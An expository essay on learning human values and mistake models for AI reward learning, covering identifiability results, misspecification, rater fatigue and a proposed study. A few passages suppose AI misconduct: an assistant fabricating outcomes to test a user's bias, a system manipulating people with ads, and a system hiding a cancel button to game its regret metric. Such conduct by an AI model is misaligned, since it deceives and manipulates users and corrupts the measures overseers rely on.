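Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rescue the learner. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

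- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing whatever they do, and always picks the worst option.

All three have very short programs relative to any other explanation that fits. Running the correct explanation's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the correct explanation is already almost a program for the behaviour. Each absurd explanation needs only that program and a few extra lines. If the correct explanation took a million bits, the absurd ones would take at most slightly more than a million.

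A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that predicts the same choices. Suppose the drinker values their health and sometimes fails to protect it. They would make the same choices if they wanted to ruin their health and had a planner that worked against their wishes. This second explanation is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the values and the planner. A learner therefore can't choose between them by preferring shorter programs.

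Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation and its mirror image are equally long, length can't be used to choose between them.

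The proof assumes that people choose from a finite set of actions and always do the same thing in the same situation. These simplifications seem harmless, since the problem still arises in the opening example, where the drinker's choices are random. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single character, but they would have to know the correct explanation first.

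Other measures of simplicity work little better. Armstrong and Mindermann find that versions of the absurd explanations still score well when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but an explanation that used one of them in some situations and another elsewhere could probably meet that requirement.

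Critics have objected that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, but one could also write a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and outputs the history of the universe. Nobody concludes from this that physics is impossible. The comparison is fair, but physicists mostly want predictions, and explanations that fit everything predict the same things. A value learner needs the reward function to decide when it should *not* do what the person would do, and explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well lead to completely different decisions.

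### How strong an assumption the learner needs

People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

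In the drinker's case, assuming that being rested adds no push is enough to fix Δ at +1. A much weaker assumption, that the push when rested has size less than 1, still settles which option is better. That push is Δ − 1, so Δ must be positive. The designer only has to believe that any bias in rested people is too weak to have produced their usual answer by itself.

If the designer assumes that the push when rested is at most 0.5 in either direction, Δ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) handles ranges like this by scoring an estimate on its worst error over all the reward functions that fit. An estimate of 1 could be wrong by at most 0.5, while an estimate of 1.5 could be wrong by 1. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single value, but the range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

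A designer could base such assumptions on what people call mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that these judgements vary. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. So a designer who defines mistakes this way still has to decide which people to ask, when and how.

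The definition is very short because what people say and write already contains the details. This weakens the conjecture that every sensible explanation must be long. But we still can't use Occam's razor to find the sensible explanation, because the absurd ones are just as short.

Horter and colleagues' method for lowering β for biased answers includes a small example of a normative assumption. For one of their two sets of test questions, a language model compares a pair of answers and picks the more biased one. For some types of bias, it consistently picked the wrong answer. They therefore used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where the model's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them there. Without those labels, a detector that is always wrong looks as consistent as one that is always right, which is the mirror-image problem again. Twenty examples were enough to show which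 way the scores pointed, but somebody had to label them. Labelling is easy for a probability puzzle with a correct answer, but much harder for a decision about whether to have another drink.

### Evidence from the brain and from evolution

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers evidence from behaviour, so it might not apply to evidence about how people reach their decisions. They discuss this possibility using a game of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

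Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low, she wants him to win. But this works only if the reader knows which quantity in the procedure is her chance of winning, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

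In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent: what it does in every situation, what its internal parts are, and what those parts mean. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked him whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless someone also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

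That seems too pessimistic about neuroscience, which could provide partial evidence. Suppose scans showed that a drunk person's brain barely registers tomorrow's headache when the bottle is in view. This would support the theory that alcohol narrows attention over the theory that drunk people weigh the headache properly and decide the wine is worth it. The designer would still have to assume that ignoring a relevant consequence is a mistake, but most people would accept that more readily than a general claim that sober choices are better.

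Evolutionary reasoning can also make some mechanisms more plausible than others before the learner sees any data. Human judgement evolved mostly in sober people, and drunkenness looks like a breakdown, so a designer might reasonably think alcohol is more likely to add a distortion than to remove one. If this justifies odds of 9 to 1 for the alcohol explanation, the assistant has a reason to side with the noon self. But these odds need better support than starting odds usually do, because the drinker's choices would never correct them.

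Knowing how alcohol changes people's behaviour also doesn't settle which of their choices are mistakes. Suppose the designer is certain that alcohol works by removing people's worry about what others think. That worry could be a bias that distorts their sober choices, or it could reflect something they care about, and knowing how the worry arose would not settle which it is.

If people's behaviour were judged by evolution's standard, reproductive success, contraception would be one of the worst mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that researchers might explain many biases as the best use of limited thinking in an ancestral environment, and that this could provide prior probabilities for different planners. But they consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not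 the case". Dearnaley's proposal to define human values as evolved preferences partly avoids this objection, because an evolved preference need not be a preference for having children. But his definition is itself a normative assumption, which he could not have found in the data.

Natural selection doesn't directly rule out an animal whose values are the opposite of what its behaviour suggests. An animal that wanted to starve but always failed would eat as well as any other and leave as many offspring. Selection could work against it only through side effects, such as the energy its extra brain circuits would need. This is another reason to treat evolution as a source of hints about mechanisms.

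### Whether the assistant can find out by experiment

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether an assistant could detect a user's bias by changing what happens to the user, rather than only watching. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, learns from the results and gradually settles on whichever seems best. A biased user misperceives some of the results, and the assistant sees only the choices.

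Biechy and colleagues first consider a bias that never changes. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a customer remembers every good meal correctly but remembers a fifth of the bad ones as good. The customer will think 60 percent of the meals are good, since 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. An unbiased customer of a restaurant that serves good meals 60 percent of the time would think the same. The researchers prove that the two customers' choices follow exactly the same pattern, so nobody could distinguish the customers from their choices alone. In simulations, several classifiers trained on thousands of histories of each type did no better than chance.

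Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the user already believes. The more certain a biased user is that an option is good, the more often they see its failures as successes. In simulations, these users often became stuck on a poor option, and after 1,000 choices they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users. The assistant can detect the bias by making the favourite option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have stopped. This test separated the two types almost completely in 16 rounds when the assistant could force the user to keep choosing the option, and in 27 rounds when users were free to choose.

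This improves on passive observation, but it wouldn't settle the drinker's case. The test can entirely miss a constant bias, such as "alcohol adds a push of 2". It also assumes the designer already knows what form the bias takes. Biechy and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated users and language models, and they say 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They also think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, which would rule out the test in the form they analyse.

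The test works because the user can be wrong about a fact. The assistant knows that the option failed and can see whether the user responds. It could use the same idea honestly with a drinker who believes that wine helps them sleep, by showing them a month of their own sleep records. If they accept that they sleep badly after wine and still want the bottle, the assistant has corrected the belief but still faces the original question about values.

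An assistant that can intervene can also change the behaviour it interprets. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. The customers may be rational and want whatever the advertisements made them want, or the advertisements may have overridden what they wanted. The sales figures fit both explanations, and recognising that the system has overridden the customers' reward function requires knowing that function.

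### The cost of a wrong mistake model

Since a designer has to assume something, it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does. Researchers mostly study this with simulated people, because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

Chan and colleagues gave simulated people different biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an illusion of control, and had a learner infer their reward functions from their behaviour. In one set of experiments, the learner had to choose among 64 possible reward functions. When it wrongly assumed that a biased person was merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. The learner that saw 100 drunk reports and assumed only noise had the same problem.

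Suppose, for example, that a walker can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, but plans only a few steps ahead and never considers the larger one. Because the walker heads steadily for the nearby reward, a learner that assumes mistakes are random will infer that the distant one can't be much better.

Their driving simulation shows how biased behaviour can reveal more about someone's values than rational behaviour, if the bias is modelled correctly. A far-sighted driver merged between two cars in much the same way under all four reward functions tested. A short-sighted driver merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the right reward function, and the far-sighted driver's provided almost none. In the experiments with 64 reward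 functions, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

In many of the simulations, the learner did much better than the noise-only learner even when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. This is encouraging for mistake models, because psychologists usually know the direction of a bias long before they can measure its size in a particular person.

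In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for guarantees that reward inference can tolerate errors in the model of the person, but their first result, which Dragan mentions in her talk, was discouraging. For any data and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the one the learner infers.

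In an invented example, an assistant asks a person how much to spend on wine. They can name any sum up to £100, to the penny, so there are about 10,000 possible answers, all roughly equally likely. If the person would be better off without wine, however, they have an odd habit of naming £17.43 once in every thousand answers. A model that omits this habit is wrong about only 0.1% of their answers. But when the person names £17.43, an assistant using that model misses evidence that should have multiplied the odds that they would be better off without wine by 10. With more possible answers, the evidence could be stronger still and the habit even rarer.

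Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since the model has to be wrong about precisely the answers that the learner happens to observe. Their second result excludes these cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward, a stricter version of the condition described earlier. In that case:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

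The model's error is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving this error halves the limit on the error in the reward. The constant c reflects how sharply a person's choices respond to what is at stake. For the standard formula with Δ between −1 and +1, c is about 0.42 for the rested person (β = 2) and about 0.06 for the drunk person (β = 0.5). The same model error could therefore cause about seven times as much error in the reward for the drunk person as for the rested one.

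The guarantee is hard to use for checking a mistake model against behaviour, because it measures the model's error using the person's true reward function. Suppose the alcohol explanation is correct but the assistant believes the sobriety explanation. Given the true Δ of +1, the assistant's model predicts that the person will stop 95 percent of the time when rested and 73 percent when drunk, while the actual rates are 73 and 27 percent. But the assistant infers a Δ of −1, and with that value its predictions are perfect, so it never notices the error. Hong and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside by assuming that the data would single out the right reward function if the model were correct.

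They also tested the guarantee on data from ten people playing a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model came closer to the players' actual behaviour, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This is useful evidence from real people, but the experimenters could check the estimates only because they had chosen the landing site, and there is no such check for a drinker's goals.

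Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the usual models before the error in the inferred reward passes a given limit, continuing work begun in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that nobody will realistically build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

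These findings differ partly because the researchers allowed for different errors. Chan and colleagues tried a handful of known biases, Hong and colleagues excluded sudden jumps in behaviour, and Skalse and Abate considered errors of every kind. A designer is probably better off knowing roughly which bias is present than having a model that predicts behaviour slightly more accurately but is wrong in some unknown way.

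*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong value for a constant β changes only the scale of the inferred reward function. If a person's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 2, every value comes out at a quarter of its true size. The learner still ranks the options correctly, though it could go wrong when it compares them with a harm measured in some other way. An error in b is more serious because it can reverse the ranking.

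An error confined to a few situations can also do lasting damage. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, considers two possible worlds that differ in what people want only in situations where their feedback is misleading. If the learner can ask only a limited number of informative questions, it can't reliably tell which world it is in, so it can't avoid some loss. For the drinker, those situations would be around midnight, so an assistant could predict every daytime choice and still be wrong about what to do after the third glass.

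In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can reduce the mismatch by influencing people to express their preferences in the way the learner's model assumes. This could make ratings much easier to interpret when raters and developers agree on what makes an answer good. It is riskier with personal values, because people who have learned to answer this way will fit the model better whether or not it describes what they care about.

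## How a mistake model can be learned

Behaviour alone fits too many explanations, so every method for learning a mistake model makes an assumption that goes beyond the data. Some methods assume that most raters are usually right. Others assume that people's errors follow a known pattern, that people are nearly rational, or that somebody knows the correct answer to a few of the questions. Each method fails when its assumption is false, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others when the person is drunk or exhausted.

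### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several doctors misjudges patients when nobody knows the right answers. The method takes several raters' answers to the same questions and assumes that the raters make errors independently and that most of them do better than chance. It guesses the right answers and scores each rater against them, then uses the scores to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

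Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each compare the same ten pairs of chatbot answers. All three agree on four pairs. Cara alone disagrees on four, Ann alone on one, and Ben alone on one. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can also represent a bias.

1. Take the majority answer as right. Ann and Ben are then right nine times out of ten, and Cara six times.
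2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each pair. Where Ben disagrees with Ann and Cara, Ann's and Ben's votes cancel out, and Cara's vote leaves odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of the majority answer. Where Cara disagrees with Ann and Ben, the odds are (9 × 9)/1.5, or 54 to 1, against her.
3. Score the raters again, using these probabilities. Cara's accuracy falls to 52 percent, and Ann's and Ben's to 89 percent.

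After a few more rounds, Cara's accuracy settles at 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. On the two pairs where she had the deciding vote, the method now rates both answers as equally likely, while a majority vote would have produced a winner.

Now suppose that Cara is the only rested rater, and that Ann and Ben are near the end of a night shift and both pick whichever answer sounds more confident. The ten sets of answers could be the same as before, and the method would again rate Ann and Ben as reliable, because it counts their agreement as evidence that they are right, whatever caused it. The data would fit equally well if Ann and Ben were wrong 89 percent of the time, and the method avoids that explanation only because it starts with a majority vote.

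The same problem could arise with the drinker. If the assistant treats the person when rested, after two glasses and after a bottle as three raters, the last two share a bias towards wine and will outvote the first. A few questions with known answers would help, because the designer could use them to score each rater directly. Even then, a developer couldn't easily measure the benefit of more accurate ratings. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that the link between the quality of preference labels and the performance of the trained model is unclear.

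### Writing the biases in by hand

A designer who already knows what mistakes people make can build a model of those mistakes into the learner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and time inconsistency. Their learner is given the path someone takes around a small map with several places to eat. It models the walker as planning sensibly apart from those two faults and some random noise, and it estimates the walker's tastes, beliefs and impatience together.

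One model of impatience divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1, £110 tomorrow counts as £55, so the person takes £100 today. But £110 in 31 days counts as £3.44 and £100 in 30 days as £3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 comes. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" person does.

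In one of their examples, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice is naive and takes the shortest route to the café, which leads past the doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour suggests that she prefers the café but expects the doughnuts to tempt her, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the shop, and someone who felt no temptation would have taken the short route.

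The learner uses such detours as evidence. From two trips to the doughnut shop and one to the café by the long route, it inferred a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café. A learner without a model of time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Similarly, one evening when the drinker takes the long way home to avoid the wine shop could outweigh several midnight orders.

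The walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check these inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared the inferences with those people made from the same maps. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points. People were more willing to explain choosing a doughnut as a lapse when they had seen the walker go to the café on earlier trips. Without that history, both people and the learner rated other explanations higher, for example that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. Similarly, an assistant with no history of the drinker's choices should be slow to conclude that a midnight order is a lapse.

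A learner of this kind can only find the kinds of mistake its designer included. A designer could add drunkenness by letting k rise with each drink, but the experiments on alcohol and patience give little evidence that drinking raises k. Judging a learner by whether it agrees with people also builds in the mistakes people commonly make about each other. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

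### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could discover a demonstrator's biases without being given them. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces moves. They trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's moves on some maps, then searched for the reward function that would make it reproduce the demonstrator's moves on other maps.

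Because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and then tried two alternatives:

- The learner knows what the demonstrator wanted on some of the maps. It trains the planner on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then infers the rewards on 1,000 others.
- The demonstrator is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner on simulated maps. The learner then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

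Shah and colleagues tested the methods on twelve simulated demonstrators. Some were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or time-inconsistent, one type had no bias, and each type came with and without random noise. Each method's score was the share of the possible reward that a system would collect if it planned with the inferred reward function. On average, the learner with some known rewards scored 89.5 percent and the learner that assumed near-rationality scored 86.4 percent. A method that assumed every demonstrator was noisy but unbiased scored 79.7 percent, and one that assumed every demonstrator was perfect scored 67 percent.

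Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network introduced its own errors. The table shows the results for a demonstrator with no bias or noise.

| Planner used by the learner | Share of possible reward collected | Moves predicted correctly on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on maps with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts close to rational | 88.5% | 63.6% |
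| Network with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For this demonstrator, the exact formula did about ten points better than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that a learner gains much less by discovering biases than it loses by replacing exact planning with a network. But the exact formula was fragile, and it collected less than 9 percent with two of the noisy demonstrators.

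The right-hand column supports Christiano's claim that better prediction does not solve the problem. The exact formula inferred the best rewards even though it predicted moves worst. The network with neither assumption predicted moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The prediction scores need some caution, because several moves are often equally good and a learner gets no credit for picking a different one. Even so, a developer who chose between these planners by predictive accuracy would have chosen the network.

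Shah and colleagues ran their experiments on small simulated grids, without human participants. They also call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way everywhere, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assumption fails for someone who gets drunk every evening and plans differently then. A single network trained on that person's sober and drunk choices would learn a planner that describes neither state, so the designer would have to give it the person's condition as an extra input. Using tasks with known rewards then looks safer than assuming the person is close to rational. Rested people may be close to rational about wine, but assuming the same of drunk people would ignore the mistakes the model is supposed to learn.

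### When reliability depends on the situation

If the learner records the person's condition, it can compare answers to the same questions across conditions. Suppose it asks the drinker many times about two choices, one where stopping is better by 0.5 units and one where it is better by 1.5. With the earlier figures for β and b, the drinker chooses to stop 73 and 95 percent of the time when rested, and 32 and 44 percent of the time when drunk. The corresponding log-odds are 1 and 3 when rested, and −0.75 and −0.25 when drunk.

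From the first question to the second, the rested log-odds rise by 2 and the drunk log-odds by 0.5, so β is a quarter as large when the person is drunk. If lower reliability were the only difference, the drunk log-odds would be 0.25 and 0.75. The actual drunk log-odds are both 1 lower, so alcohol also adds a push of 1 towards the bottle. The learner can infer this without knowing the two values in advance, but only by assuming that alcohol pushes equally hard on both questions and that the rested answers have no push of their own.

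With these estimates, the learner can use the teacher-selection method of Freedman and colleagues to decide which version of the person to ask. That method did better than simpler rules on simulated problems in recommending research papers and testing vaccines.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* reports that a learner often gains more by asking a less rational teacher than a more rational one, because someone who never errs reveals which option is better but not by how much. At a rationality of β = 5, a person picks the better option more than 99 percent of the time whether it is better by 1 unit or by 2, so a hundred answers barely distinguish the two cases. At β = 0.5, they pick it 62 percent of the time in the first case and 73 percent in the second. But this works only if the learner knows the person's bias b, because a small bias would shift those percentages just as a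 different gap in value would.

The same approach could cover tired raters. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52 percent of the time in their first hour and 60 percent in their eighth. The log-odds differ by about 0.33, so a developer could increase b by roughly 0.05 an hour and subtract it. This would bring late ratings into line with early ones, but it would leave the first-hour preference for length unchanged, because comparing hours can't show whether a fresh rater is biased.

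Few researchers have tried anything like this with real raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulated two working days, with annotators whose mood varied between periods and who became more tired after set numbers of labels. The reported benefit therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions about the effects of mood and fatigue.

Some earlier methods lower β for every answer to a question that looks difficult, whereas Horter and colleagues lower it only for answers that look biased. When simulated annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, models trained with Horter and colleagues' method gave the correct answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for models trained with a fixed β. The method uses no information about the annotator, so it gives the same weight to a tired person and a rested person who choose the same answer.

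### When nobody records the condition

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the data, which would include drunkenness. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

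The rule can produce strange results. Suppose 60 percent of the drinker's reports come from noon and 40 percent from midnight, and the learner can't tell which is which. For simplicity, assume the drinker never answers at random. When rested, they rank having nothing first, then wine, beer and gin. When drunk, they rank wine first, then beer, gin and nothing.

"Nothing" beats each of the drinks in 60 percent of reports, so its average score is 60 percent. Wine beats "nothing" in only 40 percent of reports, but it always beats beer and gin, so its average score is 80 percent. The fitted reward function therefore ranks wine first, even though most reports that compared wine with "nothing" favoured "nothing". If the assistant had never asked about beer or gin, the function would have ranked "nothing" first.

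Differences between people cause the same problem as differences within one person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that a model trained on feedback from raters with different values may not rank options by how much those raters value them on average.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible scores to each option instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot ratings, some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. Their method detected the mixture, and models that used it cautiously were harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

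For the drinker, "nothing" would have a very wide range of possible scores, because it ranks first at noon and last at midnight. The designer could tell from this that something is missing from the data, but not what. Caution would also backfire, because a learner that avoids options with a very low possible score would pick the wine, which never ranks lower than second.

Testing the reward function on fresh ratings may not reveal the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those ratings come from the same strained workforce, the reward function will match them and look accurate. They add that the distortion could spread from one language model to another without further human raters, if a model that has absorbed it rates answers for training the other.

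### What tired raters leave in the data

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare detailed record of raters' work over several weeks. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, and software logged the time of every label. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped reading carefully.

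Fatigue is only one explanation, because the later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. A person's standards may drift from day to day, which would support a mistake model that includes time. But students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together, and any discussion would have raised their agreement, although they were told to work independently. With three raters and no answer key, Abdulmumin and colleagues can't show how much accuracy changed.

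Speed was a poor guide to agreement. The students' typical time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but much of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Their speed had already levelled off when agreement fell sharply. They probably got faster through practice, and later became careless because of tiredness or deadlines.

Developers can also ask a rater the same question twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from its data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. It recommends that datasets repeat items across sessions, vary the wording and randomise the order of the answers. These checks would catch many careless ratings and are cheap enough to include in any large dataset.

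Asking the same question twice measures noise much better than bias. A rested person who picks the better option 88 percent of the time gives the same answer twice 79 percent of the time. Suppose a drunk person has β = 0.5 and a strong push of 3 towards the bottle. If stopping is better by 1 unit, they ask for the bottle 92 percent of the time and give the same answer twice 86 percent of the time, so a developer who kept the more consistent rater would keep the drunk person.

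Response times give a learner another kind of information. Several recent methods use the drift–diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a boundary, then chooses. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value, so people tend to answer quickly when their preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that the model gives the same choice probabilities as the standard formula if the learner ignores the times. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats relative speed as a sign of how strong a preference is.

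Response times can also separate two causes of a low β. One rater may be careless and settle for little evidence, while another may be too confused to gather evidence efficiently. If the careless rater's boundary is half as far away as the confused rater's, but the careless rater gathers evidence twice as fast, both will pick the better option equally often, say 62 percent of the time. The confused rater will take four times as long on average. A designer could ask the careless rater to slow down, but that wouldn't help the confused one much.

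*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to an unfamiliar type of rater from their choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle if the drift–diffusion model is correct. However, if alcohol makes the evidence build up faster towards wine, the drinker will choose at exactly the same speed as someone who values wine more. Response times can't distinguish the two, which is the main obstacle in the drinker's case. They would reveal a bias towards one option that exists before the person considers either, because it makes choices of that option unusually quick.

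Public data are poorly suited to these methods. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF datasets available for analysis often contain timestamps and sometimes identify raters, but usually lack direct measures of a rater's state, breaks, workload or earlier exposure to distressing material. No well-known public preference dataset appears to record whether its raters were tired, ill or drunk, though nobody has published a check of all of them.

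Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest indirect measures, such as the length of a session, the gaps between ratings and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. They predict that the more distressing material raters see, the more they will prefer answers that comfort the user unconditionally. If ratings stay stable within sessions once the analyst accounts for topic and changes in instructions, their hypothesis becomes less plausible. Companies that employ raters already hold much of the data needed to test it.

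### Where better data could come from

The most direct evidence would be the same person's answers to the same questions when impaired and when not. Laboratory studies of illness, alcohol and sleep loss collect similar data, but mostly about gambles, effort and appetites, and rarely about the choices an assistant handles. An assistant could collect its own data by asking a user, once they are sober, about a request they made while drunk. This would give it plenty of data about ordinary requests, but the user's habits, such as drinking only after bad days, would determine which requests they made drunk and which they made sober.

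A learner could also use later retractions as signs that the original action was a mistake. People cancel orders, return purchases, delete messages and apologise, and shops and apps already record much of this. In the UK, for example, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days.

Suppose the drinker's household cancels 30 of 100 midnight orders and 5 of 100 noon orders. If people cancel half of the orders they regret, they regret 60 of the midnight orders and 10 of the noon ones. If they cancel only a quarter of the midnight orders they regret, because they have usually opened the bottle by morning, they would have to regret 120 midnight orders out of 100, so that guess must be wrong. Several other guesses would fit the same cancellations but give very different rates of regret. People also cancel for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as finding a cheaper offer elsewhere.

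If the system earns a better score when people retract less, it could improve its score by hiding the cancel button as well as by making good recommendations. A designer should keep cancelling easy and also measure regret another way, such as by asking a random sample of people about their past orders.

Human writing contains far more evidence about error than any of these records, and language models have already learned from it. In one test by Horter and colleagues, a language model identified the more biased of two answers 98 percent of the time, and at least 93 percent of the time for each of eight types of bias. This shows that models can recognise the biases that textbooks describe, but the test did not cover whether they can judge how much a sleepless night should reduce trust in a particular request.

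Written accounts are also a distorted sample of what happens. Suppose 5 percent of drunken purchases end in regret, and people describe half of those in writing but only 1 percent of the others. About 72 percent of the stories would be about regret. A model that took its estimates from these stories would give far too little weight to what drunk people say they want. Most authors are also sober when they write, so their accounts of drunkenness favour the sober point of view.

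These weaknesses matter less if a designer uses the model's knowledge only as a starting estimate. A language model's estimate could be that alcohol probably biases people towards another drink and probably doesn't affect reports of chest pain. Experiments could then measure the size of the bias and check whether alcohol affects reports of chest pain. With the model, the designer wouldn't need to list every condition and question by hand, the step that makes the approach of Evans and colleagues impractical.

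### A study that would measure the missing quantities

In a crossover study, each participant goes through every condition in random order, so researchers can compare the same person across conditions. A useful crossover study for learning a mistake model might recruit 40 adults who already drink but are not dependent on alcohol. Each would attend two evening sessions, at the same hour and at least a week apart, and receive alcohol at one and a placebo at the other. A similar study could test professional raters after a normal night's sleep and after a short one.

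On both evenings, participants would answer four kinds of question:

1. Questions with known answers, such as which of two chatbot replies contains a false statement.
2. Choices about food, drink and plans for the next day, with a varying payment for one of the options. The researchers would carry out one choice at random, so that honest answers matter.
3. Repeats of some earlier questions, with the options in a different order.
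4. Choices made beside either a tempting drink or a written reminder of the participant's own plans, to test whether alcohol pushes people towards whatever they notice.

The next day, and again a month later, participants would say which choices they stood by. The two evenings would use different but equally difficult versions of the questions, since people remember their answers.

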